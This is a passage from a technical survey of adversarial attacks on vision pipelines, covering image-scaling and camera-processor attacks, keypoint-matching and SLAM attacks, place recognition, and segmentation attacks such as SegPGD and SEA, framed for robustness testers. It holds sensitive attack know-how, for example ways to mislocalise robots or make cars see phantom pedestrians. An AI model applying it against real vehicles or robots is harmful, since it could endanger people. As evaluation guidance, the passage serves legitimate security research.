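Someone testing their own pipeline can measure the scaling weights directly, as Xiao and colleagues do, by giving the routine a black image with a white diagonal and shrinking it in one direction only. Each output value divided by 255 is approximately one entry of the matrix L, and columns of zeros mark the rows of the image that the routine does not use. The routine can leave most of a large camera frame unused. Xiao and colleagues mention an early self-driving network with an input of 200 by 66 pixels and recommended cameras with frames of up to 1928 by 1208. Bilinear scaling with a fixed kernel of width 2 would use at most about 2% of the pixels in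 such a frame.

### Attacks on the image signal processor

Most camera sensors record only one colour at each position, through an array of tiny filters. The common Bayer pattern repeats a square of one red, one blue and two green filters. The image signal processor balances the colours, fills in the two missing colours at each position (demosaicing), removes noise and adjusts the tone. It may also crop, shrink or compress the result. Each manufacturer chooses its own steps and often keeps them secret.

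Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, fitted an image-scaling attack to a particular processor. They changed the raw data so that the processor would produce an ordinary-looking photograph, which would then turn into the target when the software shrank it. Their attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert_2^2 + \frac{c}{M}\lVert \mathrm{scale}(h(x')) - T\rVert_2^2$$

where h is the processor, x the original raw data, x′ the modified data, and N and M the sizes of the full and the shrunken image. The first term keeps the photograph looking normal, and the second brings the shrunken version close to the target. The weight c sets the balance between them.

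Minimising this loss by gradient descent requires the derivative of h. Li and Chen first used two simple processors whose derivatives they could compute, one with only demosaicing and one that also had a noise filter. With c at 2.5 or 10, every shrunken image received the target's class. At 10, however, the change to the raw data for all five targets exceeded the researchers' limit for a deceptive image.

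Real processors contain steps that have no useful derivative or that outsiders cannot inspect. For these, Li and Chen trained a neural network as a stand-in:

1. Feed many pieces of raw data to the real processor and record the colour images it produces.
2. Train the stand-in to produce the same images from the same raw data.
3. Compute the attack using the stand-in's gradients.
4. Pass the finished raw data through the real processor and score the result.

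The attack on OpenISP, an image signal processor, did not use the processor's derivatives. All attack images were classified as the target's class after both nearest-neighbour and bicubic scaling. With bicubic scaling, however, the change exceeded the researchers' limit for two of the five targets, so the 100% success rate again measures only classification, not how well the change was hidden.

The attack also succeeded against VGG-19, ResNet, Inception-v3 and a commercial animal classifier, and the detector YOLOv5 reported the target's class. In each case, Li and Chen adjusted the target to the application's input size and assumed that OpenISP had processed the raw data. The attack is therefore generic across models, and to some extent across tasks, but the results do not show that it transfers to another processor. A stand-in trained on one processor may not reproduce another's noise filter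 or tone curve.

Another experiment suggests that such transfer could be poor. When Li and Chen applied a mean or median filter to the modified raw data, the attack's success rate fell to zero. They had not recomputed the attack to account for the filter, so the result shows that an unexpected processing step can destroy the pattern, but not how well filtering would withstand an adaptive attack.

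An attacker may want the attack to fail on cameras other than the target. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on camera pipelines in autonomous vehicles, describes an attack designed to work only on specific processors. The attacker could enforce this by adding a loss term that keeps the output correct on all other processors. A test on a single camera model could then miss the attack. To measure transfer, the tester can pass the same modified raw data through a second processor, or through the first one with different settings.

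Kühr and colleagues found that security researchers had paid little attention to this part of the pipeline. Of the 42 security papers they reviewed, 14 deal mainly with the physical scene, 15 with the sensor, and only five with preparing the image for the network. Three of those five are about scaling attacks, one presents the processor-specific attack, and one proposes a defence. No paper in the review targeted the processing steps on the sensor chip or the colour filter array. The lack of work on colour filter arrays matters because carmakers often use arrays with clear elements in place of some coloured ones. Demosaicing works differently for these arrays, so results from the Bayer pattern may not apply.

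### When preprocessing destroys a perturbation

The same steps can weaken attacks that don't target scaling. Suppose a perturbation alternately adds and subtracts 8 levels from pixel to pixel in a chessboard pattern. Fourfold area scaling averages it to zero. Random, independent changes of plus or minus 8 levels shrink to a root-mean-square size of 2, because averaging 16 independent values divides their spread by four. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps the full 8 levels in the pixels it copies but discards the others, which can break up a pattern that relies on neighbouring pixels.

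An attacker who knows the resizing routine can avoid this weakening of the perturbation by including the routine in the gradient computation. Under area scaling, the attack shifts the values of all 16 pixels in a block in the same direction, so the shrunken pixel changes by the full 8 levels. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, the attack only has to change the pixel that the routine copies. In both cases, the attacker can make the same change to the network's input as without resizing, apart from rounding. A perturbation that fails after resizing is therefore weak evidence that resizing protects the network.

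The tester can separate the two effects by running each attack twice with the same budget at the same stage. In the first run, the attack uses only the network's gradients, and the tester passes the finished image through the real preprocessing. In the second, the attack also uses gradients through the preprocessing, with a differentiable approximation for any step that has no derivative. The difference between the two scores shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the preprocessing. The random-noise control must go through the same preprocessing, because area scaling weakens random noise too.

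The tester must also enlarge a universal perturbation computed at the network's input size before adding it to a camera frame. Repeating each pixel as a four-by-four block preserves the perturbation exactly under aligned fourfold downscaling by area averaging or nearest neighbour. Smoother enlargement may blur it and make the generic baseline look weaker than it is.

An image-scaling attack may change individual pixels by 100 levels or more, so it does not belong in a comparison at ε = 8. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) treats the scaling algorithm and the model as two targets within one system, and the tester should likewise report results for each separately. For the scaling attack, the useful figures are the success rate at each scaling ratio and the root-mean-square change to the full-size image.

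## Attacks on keypoint detectors and image matching

Many vision pipelines estimate where the camera is as well as identify what is in view. They find the same physical points in two images and compute how the camera moved between them. This kind of image matching supports 3D reconstruction, image search and SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot builds a map while tracking its position on it. A successful attack on matching leaves the system with a wrong position or no position at all.

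### From points to a common geometry

A typical matching pipeline has four steps:

1. Detection: compute a response for every position in the image and keep the peaks above a threshold as keypoints. These are distinctive points, such as corners, that the software can find again from another viewpoint.
2. Description: turn the small area around each keypoint into a vector, the descriptor.
3. Matching: pair each descriptor with the nearest one in the other image, usually rejecting pairs whose second-best candidate is almost as close.
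4. Verification: discard matches that fit no common geometry, usually with RANSAC (random sample consensus).

Engineers designed the older detectors, SIFT and ORB, by hand. SIFT finds blobs by subtracting differently blurred copies of the image, and describes each one by the directions in which brightness changes around it. Some researchers have also used SIFT to defend classifiers. ORB finds corners by comparing a pixel with a ring of neighbours and describes them with a string of bits, which suits small robots. SuperPoint, a neural network, divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. For each cell, one head selects a position or a "dustbin" class that means "no keypoint", and another head produces the descriptors. GCNv2 is also a learned detector, and GCN-SLAM combines it with the mapping software of ORB-SLAM2.

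If the scene is flat, a 3 × 3 matrix called a homography maps every point in one image to its position in the other, and four matches are enough to compute it. RANSAC draws four matches at random, computes the homography, counts how many other matches agree with it, and repeats. It keeps the homography with the most support. To draw at least one sample of four correct matches with probability p, it needs

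$$N = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^4)}$$

samples, where w is the share of correct matches. With w = 0.5, one sample in 16 is free of errors, and 99% confidence takes 72 samples. If an attack lowers w to 0.2, only one sample in 625 is free of errors, and the number rises to 2,876. Software that still stopped after 72 samples would have an 11% chance of drawing a good one. An attacker can therefore cause a failure or a delay just by adding wrong matches, even if RANSAC would reject every one of them given enough time.

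### A weak point at every step

Detection is sensitive to small perturbations where the response is near the threshold. If the threshold is 10, a small perturbation can remove a keypoint with a response of 10.3 and create one where the response was 9.8. Many pipelines keep only a fixed number of the strongest points, so false peaks can also displace real ones that the attacker did not alter. An attack on description makes descriptors of the same physical point less similar or those of different points more similar. Repeated structure, such as a row of identical windows, weakens matching because several candidates match equally well. Verification fails if the false matches are consistent with one another.

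Riba, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Kornia*, attacked all of these steps together to demonstrate their software library, which provides derivatives for classical image processing. They took two photographs that did not match, chose a homography H, and changed both photographs until the software found matches consistent with H. The attack minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum (p_1 - Hp_2)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum \left(1 + d(D_1, D_2) - d(D_1, D_{neg})\right) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum (I - I_{init})^2$$

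The first term moves a keypoint p₁ in one image to the place where H maps a keypoint p₂ from the other. The second reduces the distance d between their descriptors and increases the distance to the closest competitor, D_neg. The third penalises changes to the images. For example, if the wanted partner is at distance 0.9 and the competitor at 0.6, the matcher picks the competitor. An attack that changes these distances to 0.3 and 0.8 makes the matcher pick the wanted partner by a clear margin.

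The attack used SIFT descriptors, which have no trained weights, so hand-crafted features can also be attacked. The attacker needs only a derivative, or a smooth substitute such as the library's soft version of peak selection. The false matches survived RANSAC. But this was a single demonstration without a success rate or a fixed budget, and Riba and colleagues concede that the changes are not quite imperceptible. The attacker also had to edit both images, whereas a robot often compares its camera image with a stored map that an outsider cannot change.

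### Patches that match each other

An attacker who cannot edit pixels may still be able to place a pattern in the scene. *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor* (Pao, Lai and Lin, 2024) digitally inserted two patches into each scene, shaped so that one patch seen from the first viewpoint resembled the other seen from the second. The software then tends to match points on one patch to points on the other.

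The evaluation used 59 image sequences from HPatches, a benchmark with known homographies, and measured the share of image corners that the estimated homography placed within five pixels of their true positions. The paper writes this tolerance as ε, which here does not mean an attack budget. The table gives that share for different patterns and patch sizes.

| Pattern | SuperPoint, 128 pixels | SuperPoint, 256 pixels | SIFT, 128 pixels |
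|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Plain chessboard | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Optimised to create keypoints anywhere | 0.56 | 0.52 | – |
| Optimised for one position in each cell | 0.58 | 0.59 | – |
| Optimised starting from a chessboard | 0.38 | – | 0.59 |

The plain chessboard did more damage than either of the patterns optimised from other starting images, although drawing it requires no access to the model. Almost any detector responds strongly to its corners, and SuperPoint was first trained on similar synthetic shapes. Optimising the chessboard for SuperPoint added another six points on SuperPoint but nothing on SIFT. The part of the attack that depended on SuperPoint's weights therefore did not transfer, though the repeated structure did to some extent. The chessboard is tailored to matching but generic across models, and anyone testing a matching pipeline should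 include it as a simple baseline.

The attack's effect depends on size. At 64 pixels, even the chessboard lowered the score only to 0.57. The optimised chessboard was also less effective when the pattern's size did not fit the area it filled, with scores of 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.38. A printed patch would constantly have this problem because its apparent size changes with distance.

### Disturbing a complete SLAM system

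In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM without using its detector. They ran FGSM on InceptionResNetV2, an image classifier, to perturb each video frame separately, and fed the altered frames to the SLAM system. The perturbations are image-specific and tailored to classification, but generic with respect to the SLAM system's task and model. The attack is therefore a baseline rather than a tailored attack, although they describe it as tailored to feature detectors.

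For five indoor recordings, the table shows the average position error and the share of frames in which the system found no position. The three budgets are set on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and correspond to about 13, 26 and 77 levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Recording | No attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.21 m, 0% | 0.30 m, 75.7% | 0.39 m, 75.8% | 0.72 m, 76.6% |
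| floor | 0.33 m, 14.0% | 0.35 m, 14.7% | 0.47 m, 26.8% | 0.67 m, 45.2% |
| desk | 0.02 m, 0% | 0.03 m, 0% | 0.04 m, 0% | 0.14 m, 0% |
| desk2 | 0.04 m, 0.2% | 0.06 m, 0% | 0.07 m, 0.6% | 0.97 m, 96.0% |
| room | 0.16 m, 0% | 0.52 m, 0% | 0.63 m, 38.5% | 0.67 m, 39.1% |

The main result, 76% of frames lost, comes from the first recording alone. Gkeka and colleagues attribute the damage to false keypoints that change position between frames because each frame gets a different perturbation. Consistent with this, targeted attacks were weaker when every frame had the same target label. A universal perturbation might behave quite differently, since its keypoints would stay at fixed positions in the image, as if the camera had stopped, but Gkeka and colleagues did not test this.

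The experiments also lacked a random-noise control, which matters more here than for a classifier because strong noise can create false corners on a plain wall. Some results look partly accidental. Perturbing only the regions around detected objects made the system lose 91.9% of frames in "desk2" at ε = 0.005, about one intensity level, but none at ε = 0.05. A single missed match can determine whether a tracker recovers, so testers should run each recording several times and report the spread of results.

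The same images also disrupted DXSLAM, another system with learned features. At ε = 0.05, it lost 95.7% of frames in the "360" recording, up from 9.3%. The result for "desk" is much weaker evidence, because DXSLAM lost 65.8% of those frames without any attack.

### Recognising a place from a single vector

Matching keypoints against every image in a large map is slow. Visual place recognition instead summarises each image as one vector, retrieves the reference image with the nearest vector, and uses its recorded location as the position estimate. SLAM systems use the same idea for loop closure, where they recognise a place they have visited before and correct the map.

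In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) overwrote parts of these vectors with constants, random numbers, values from earlier camera images or values from the reference database. Three place-recognition models withstood the constants and random numbers fairly well. Values copied from the database did the most damage. Averaged over all types of attack, the error rose sharply once the attacker replaced 40% to 50% of a vector.

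A calculation shows why that range is critical. Suppose a camera image has a similarity of 0.8 to its true place and zero to all others. If the attacker replaces a share s of its vector with values from a wrong place, the similarity to the true place falls to about 0.8(1 − s), while the similarity to the wrong place rises to about s. The two similarities are equal at s = 0.44. Replacing the same share with random numbers also lowers the similarity to the true place, but it doesn't bring the vector closer to any particular wrong place.

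These attacks alter vectors that the network has already computed, so they test the search rather than the handling of camera images. In a separate experiment, Malone and colleagues changed pixels, using FGSM on the model MixVPR and 3,876 images from a drive through Oxford. The share of images that MixVPR located within 3 metres fell from 86.2% to 24.5%. The perturbations transferred less well to three other models, whose scores fell from 71.1% to 60.2%, from 68.0% to 45.6% and from 84.8% to 67.9%. Only these last three results are black-box, although Malone and colleagues describe the setting as black-box. They also used the true locations to compute the attack and do not state ε, so their figures are hard to compare with those for other attacks.

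Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, exploit the compression that makes such a search fast. Product quantisation cuts a vector into, say, eight parts and replaces each part with the number of the nearest of 256 stored examples, called centroids. A small change near the border between two centroids can therefore change the stored code abruptly. Choosing the nearest centroid has no useful gradient, so the attack substitutes a smooth probability for each one:

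$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\tau\, f \cdot c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, f \cdot c_j)}$$

where f is one part of the vector, c_k a centroid and τ a constant that sets how sharply the probability favours the best one. The attack tries to lower the probability of the original centroid and to distort the whole distribution.

The attack lowered the share of correctly located images on a Pittsburgh dataset from 85.2% to 47.1%, with a stated pixel budget of 8 levels and 32-bit codes. Plain PGD lowered it to 59.6%. The paper's text gives 36.9% for the attack, but its results table shows that this figure is for 16-bit codes. Some of the advantage over PGD may come from the bounded changes that the method also adds directly to the features, rather than from its better loss. One printed formula has the wrong sign, so minimising it would bring the attacked distribution closer to the original.

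Li and Shang then tested a ground robot and a drone outdoors, where the attack increased the error measured against GPS. They injected the perturbations into the localisation software once per second. An attacker with that much access might find it easier to overwrite the position directly, so the tests provide little evidence of what somebody could do with a printed pattern.

### Competing claims to be first

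In *Kornia* (2019), the first paper on the software library, the developers knew of no attack on local feature matching. A year later, Riba and colleagues narrowed that claim to targeted attacks and credited Anjum, Ali and Hussain, who in 2019 had stopped images from matching by placing noisy patches on the response peaks of hand-crafted detectors. That 2019 attack also contradicts the suggestion by Pao and colleagues that theirs was the first patch attack on local features in general, though it may well be the first on SuperPoint.

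The SuperPoint patch predates the attack by Gkeka and colleagues, who claim the first attack on neural feature detectors. Their attack was also not the first on a SLAM system. According to Malone and colleagues, Ikram and colleagues used a highly textured patch in 2022 to create false loop closures in ORB-SLAM. Gkeka and colleagues can still claim the first attack on a complete SLAM system that uses a learned detector. Li and Shang claim only the first attack on product quantisation in localisation, and they took the smooth probabilities from a 2022 attack on the same kind of compression in image search.

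None of the papers on keypoints compares its attack with an earlier one on the same system, so their results do not show which attack is strongest.

### Does the geometric check protect the pipeline?

RANSAC works well against false matches that point in all directions, since hardly any of them support the same homography, but it can fail when many false matches agree. If 200 of 1,000 matches are correct, 300 are false but fit a single homography, and 500 are scattered, RANSAC favors the false homography because it has more inliers, and drawing more samples makes this outcome more likely. RANSAC also needs only 567 samples to find the false homography with 99% confidence, compared with 2,876 for the correct one.

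Even without an attacker, places that look alike produce many wrong measurements that are consistent with one another, as Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*. They model the correlation between these errors instead of treating each one as independent.

*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) deliberately uses the effect by adding patches and objects to a T-junction so that it resembles a stretch of straight road elsewhere on the map. ORB-SLAM2 found 34 matching keypoints between the two places, enough to pass its checks. When the vehicle reached the junction, the system reported a loop closure and moved its position estimate to the other road. The experiment covers one pair of places, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would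 work.

The geometric check still makes the attacker's task harder. Scattered noise, like that from a classifier's gradients, mostly leaves the system lost, which software can detect and respond to by slowing the vehicle. To produce a confident wrong position, the attacker has to choose a false geometry and build matches that fit it, perhaps at two separate places. But RANSAC accepts matches that are a few pixels off, so if an attack shifts many keypoints slightly in the same direction, they all pass and bias the result. Something like this may have happened in the "desk" recording, where the error grew from 0.02 to 0.14 metres with no lost frames, although Gkeka and colleagues did not examine the cause. A place-recognition system that relies only on the nearest vector has no geometric check.

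### Measure the trajectory as well as the matches

Match counts can be nearly identical for a harmless patch and a harmful one. In experiments by Pao and colleagues, the 256-pixel chessboard attracted 18% of the keypoints in the first view, and 71% of those were matched to the wrong patch. For the pattern optimised for one position in each cell, the figures were 20% and 73%. Yet the chessboard cut the score to 0.15, while the score with the optimised pattern was 0.59. The difference probably lies in how the matches were arranged, which these counts don't measure.

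Ordinary bad conditions produce similar contradictions. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) simulated weather and camera faults rather than optimised attacks. With dirt on the lens, the software followed each ORB keypoint for an average of about 121 frames, up from 106, but the number of matches fell from 207 to 115. Judged by tracking time alone, dirt would appear to help. In a separate run on an indoor recording, ORB-SLAM3's position error rose from 1 to 6 centimetres under the heaviest dirt.

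Position error can mislead because it depends on how lost frames are treated. Gkeka and colleagues give each lost frame the last known position. In the "360" recording, the system lost three quarters of the frames at ε = 0.05, but the average error rose by only 9 centimetres, perhaps because the camera mainly turned on the spot. In the "room" recording, the system lost no frames at the same budget, but the error was more than three times as large. A test report should therefore give the share of lost frames, the position error and the rule for lost frames.

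Errors may also appear some time after the attacked frames that cause them. In another test on the "room" recording, Gkeka and colleagues perturbed a frame only if the previous one had taken unusually long to process. They attacked 39% of the frames, and the average error was 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 when they attacked every frame. Much of the increase in error came after frame 880 but resulted mainly from frames attacked earlier, so the matches at the moment of failure would not have revealed the cause.

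A system can go abruptly from working to failing. In simulated fog at night, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 0.3 metres to 28 metres when visibility fell from 24 metres to 21. Hefny and colleagues located this transition by repeatedly halving the interval between a setting that passed and one that failed. A tester can search for the critical ε in the same way, but should also try a few values on either side, because the erratic "desk2" results show that a larger ε does not always do more damage.

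## Attacks on segmentation networks

A segmentation network classifies every pixel separately, often more than 100,000 per image, so an attacker has to change many predictions with one perturbation. PGD can in principle do this by following the gradient of the classification loss averaged over all pixels, but its progress slows once part of the image is misclassified, which makes the network seem more robust than it is.

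### Why the average loss stalls

The usual loss for each pixel is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. It has no upper limit. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, derive limits for the size of its gradient with respect to the pixel's raw scores u, for K classes:

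$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \le \lVert \nabla_u L \rVert_2^2 \le (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

Both limits are zero when the network is certain of the correct class, and they rise as p_y falls. Pixels that are already misclassified therefore influence the perturbation most, although increasing their error doesn't help the attacker. This doesn't matter for a classifier, because the attack succeeds once the single label changes.

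Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found in *SegPGD* that misclassified pixels made up most of the total loss during attacks on segmentation networks. They measure progress by the share of misclassified pixels because the loss can keep rising while that share barely changes.

### Shifting weight to the pixels that are still correct

The earliest remedy was to drop wrong pixels from the loss. In Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, each pixel n has a correct class l and a wrong class l′ that the attack aims for. At step m, DAG finds the set T_m of pixels that are still correct and computes

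$$r_m = \sum_{n \in T_m} \left[\nabla_x f_{l'}(x_m, n) - \nabla_x f_{l}(x_m, n)\right]$$

where f stands for the raw class scores. It scales r_m so that the largest change is half an intensity level, adds it to the image, and repeats this up to 200 times. On 736 photographs, DAG cut the mIoU of an early network, FCN-VGG, from 65.5% to 4.1%. When Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the perturbations, the score returned to 65.5%, so the damage came from the pattern and not from its strength.

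DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. It keeps adding steps, with no cap on their sum, until no pixel is classified correctly. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) points out that the attack rarely reaches that goal on street scenes, even after hundreds of steps. The released code stops once 99% of the pixels are misclassified.

Ignoring wrong pixels also allows later steps to make them correct again. SegPGD therefore brings them back gradually:

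$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{\text{correct}} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{\text{wrong}} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

where H and W are the image's height and width, t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The first step counts only correct pixels, and by the last step both groups have almost equal weight. Gu and colleagues describe DAG as essentially the case in which λ stays at zero.

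Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the schedule with a weight that depends on each prediction:

$$L = \sum_i \cos(p_i, y_i)\, L_i$$

Here p_i is the list of class probabilities for pixel i, and y_i is a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The cosine between them is near 1 when the network classifies the pixel correctly with high confidence, and near 0 when it is confidently wrong. In a targeted attack, the weight is 1 minus the cosine with the target, so the pixels furthest from the target count most. CosPGD also works for tasks such as estimating the motion of each pixel, where predictions are not simply right or wrong.

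With 100 steps and a budget of about 8 levels, PGD lowered DeepLabV3's mIoU to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7% and CosPGD to almost zero. However, Gu and colleagues had reported 2.9% for plain PGD with the same architecture, dataset, step size and number of steps, so differences in training or code can matter as much as the choice of loss.

### An ensemble with separate losses

Croce and colleagues combine three losses in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA):

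- The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the correct answer e_y. It is the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, from p and from e_y to the midpoint between them. It has an upper limit, and its gradient vanishes as p_y approaches zero.
- Masked cross-entropy is ordinary cross-entropy for correct pixels and zero for wrong ones.
- Balanced masked cross-entropy divides the masked loss by N_y, the number of training pixels in the correct class.

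The balanced loss is aimed at mIoU. For any class s, with true positives TP, false positives FP and false negatives FN,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s}$$

where N_s is the number of pixels that belong to the class. An attack that lowers the average accuracy per class therefore also lowers the ceiling on mIoU. If road covers 40% of the training pixels and pedestrians cover 1%, one pedestrian pixel counts as much as 40 road pixels.

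For each loss, SEA runs 300 steps of APGD, which adapts its step size. The first 90 steps use twice the final budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the final budget, and the last 120 use the final budget itself. Each time the budget shrinks, SEA clips the perturbation to the new limit. In the researchers' tests, this almost always did more damage than running all 300 steps at the final budget. SEA then keeps the most damaging result for each image. Because mIoU is computed over all images together, for that metric SEA swaps results one image at a time until the score stops falling.

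On a network trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 12 levels, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, SegPGD 45.3% and SEA 28.1%. SEA used three times as many steps in total as the other two attacks, but masked cross-entropy alone lowered pixel accuracy to 31.5% with the same 300 steps they used.

SegPGD left fewer pixels correct than CosPGD in all 18 of these comparisons, which contradicts the results of Agnihotri and colleagues. Croce and colleagues had to write their own versions of both attacks, so differences in the code may again explain the contradiction.

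### One step on four pixels

Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at pixel A, 0.6 at B, 0.05 at C and 0.01 at D, so only C and D are misclassified so far. Raising one input value weakens the correct class at A and B and strengthens it at C and D, by the same amount at each pixel. The attack should raise this value, because B is close to changing class and C and D would stay misclassified after a small change.

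The table shows what each pixel contributes to the gradient. The contribution is 1 − p for cross-entropy and ½p(1 − p)ln((1 + p)/p) for the JS divergence, where p is the probability of the correct class. A positive sum makes the attack raise the input value.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.95 | −0.99 | −1.44 |
| DAG | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
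| SegPGD, first step; masked cross-entropy | +0.10 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | +0.05 | +0.20 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| CosPGD | +0.10 | +0.33 | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.37 |
| JS divergence | +0.03 | +0.12 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.06 |

PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so plain cross-entropy moves the value in the wrong direction and makes the network more confident about B. SegPGD initially moves the value in the right direction, but would reverse at step 42 of 100 if the probabilities did not change.

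If C and D were only moderately wrong, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the sum for the JS divergence would be −0.11. This loss therefore puts weight on keeping recently changed pixels wrong. Croce and colleagues suggest that this is why the loss tends to work best at small budgets, where many wrong pixels are close to changing back. Masked cross-entropy tends to work best at large budgets, where most wrong pixels are unlikely to change back.

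The CosPGD row treats the cosine as a fixed weight, but the printed formula places it inside the gradient. Code that also differentiates the cosine would push C and D back towards the correct class, because the product of cosine and cross-entropy shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of a wrong class for a pixel. A tester should check whether the code differentiates the cosine.

### Context, erased classes and imposed scenes

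Segmentation networks label each pixel using its surroundings, and some, such as PSPNet, pool information from the whole image. A change to the pavement can therefore alter the label of a pedestrian standing on it. Nakka and Salzmann (2020) call attacks that exploit this "indirect local attacks". A tester can check for this vulnerability by confining the perturbation to one region and scoring only the pixels outside it.

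An untargeted attack can also leave part of the image correctly labelled by accident. In an example from Agnihotri and colleagues, PGD and SegPGD made the network label most of a photograph as one class that was present in it. The region where that class belonged stayed correct even after 40 steps, while CosPGD changed the labels there too.

A fixed pattern can make a segmentation network produce a wrong output that the attacker has chosen. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar et al., 2017) computes such patterns for two kinds of target. With a static target, the attacker wants the network to output the same chosen scene for every image. With a dynamic target, the attacker wants pedestrians to disappear while everything else keeps its label. The attack skips pixels that already have the target label with enough confidence, much as DAG skips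 pixels that are already misclassified.

On a dataset similar to the one used for training, the static pattern gave 78% of pixels the label from the chosen scene. The dynamic pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. Testers need both figures for the dynamic pattern because an attack that scrambled the whole image would also hide the pedestrians. About a fifth of the background also changed, which another part of the pipeline might detect. The static pattern barely worked on PSPNet, where the overlap between the output and the chosen scene was 9.5%.

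*The Attack Generator* (2019) adapts the method to enlarge the pedestrian class instead, using a single image and a budget of 15. Such an attack could make a car brake for nonexistent pedestrians.

### Promptable models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user marks, for example with a point or a box. It does not name the object, so there is no correct class to use in the losses above. *DarkSAM* (2024) notes that earlier universal attacks on segmentation have the same problem, because they need a label for every pixel.

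The attacker usually doesn't know the prompt, and a perturbation that removes the mask for one point prompt may fail for another. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* avoids this problem by attacking the image encoder, which doesn't depend on the prompt. It shows image-specific attacks with budgets of 1, 2 and 4 levels on a model set to segment everything in the picture. Its universal perturbation, computed from 100 random images, usually left almost no masks but sometimes produced many small masks that matched no object.

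*SAM Meets UAP* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conventional way of optimising over images fails to produce a universal perturbation for SAM. It instead uses contrastive learning to make the perturbation's features more similar to those of an altered copy of itself and less similar to the stored features of ordinary images. This gives the perturbation strong features of its own, in line with the earlier finding that universal perturbations dominate the images they are added to. *Segment (Almost) Nothing* did find a working perturbation by optimising over images, and its 100-image result suggests that the failure depends on the particular loss.

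*DarkSAM* disrupts both the spatial features of objects and their frequency content, meaning the image's mix of fine detail and broad areas. A tester can evaluate any of these attacks by comparing the masks produced by the same prompts before and after the attack, using many points and boxes per image. Attacks on SAM 2, the video version, must also keep working across frames.

### How far apparently robust networks fell

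A segmentation network's robustness score can depend heavily on the attack used to measure it. One example is a published PSPNet for everyday photographs, trained with DDC-AT, a method meant to make segmentation networks robust. Gu and colleagues measured its mIoU as 28.5% after 10 steps of PGD and 10.5% after 100. Croce and colleagues measured 1.3% after 300 steps of SegPGD and zero with SEA.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks at 8 levels against 22 supposedly robust networks and kept the worst result for each image. Every network whose training batches were half clean and half adversarial fell to nearly zero on every measure. These included the DDC-AT networks and the researchers' reproductions of Gu and colleagues' SegPGD-trained networks, which had not been released. Networks that the researchers trained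 only on adversarial images, using PGD or SegPGD, kept some accuracy under attack but performed much worse on clean images.

The table shows the mIoU, averaged over images, for several versions of DeepLabV3 on street scenes. The "Adam" attacks use the Adam optimiser instead of PGD's fixed steps. "Cosine" minimises the cosine similarity between the raw scores and the correct labels, which is a different loss from CosPGD's. ALMAProx, by Rony and colleagues, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify 99% of pixels.

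| Attack | Ordinary training | DDC-AT | PGD, adversarial images only | SegPGD, adversarial images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 49.6 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Adam, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 1.1 | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| Adam, cosine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 25.4 |
| SEA, JS divergence | 0.7 | 0.7 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.5 | 1.0 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| ALMAProx | 1.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
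| DAG, larger step | 1.0 | 20.8 | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| All ten attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 |

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the cosine attack tends to be strongest on ordinary networks and the SEA losses on more robust ones. In the last column, however, plain cross-entropy did the most damage. Its weakness may matter less on a robust network, where fewer pixels become confidently wrong. DAG did nothing to the two most robust networks, and testing with DAG alone would have made DDC-AT look more robust than it was. Halmosi and colleagues had to clip DAG and ALMAProx to 8 levels, a limit neither attack was designed for.

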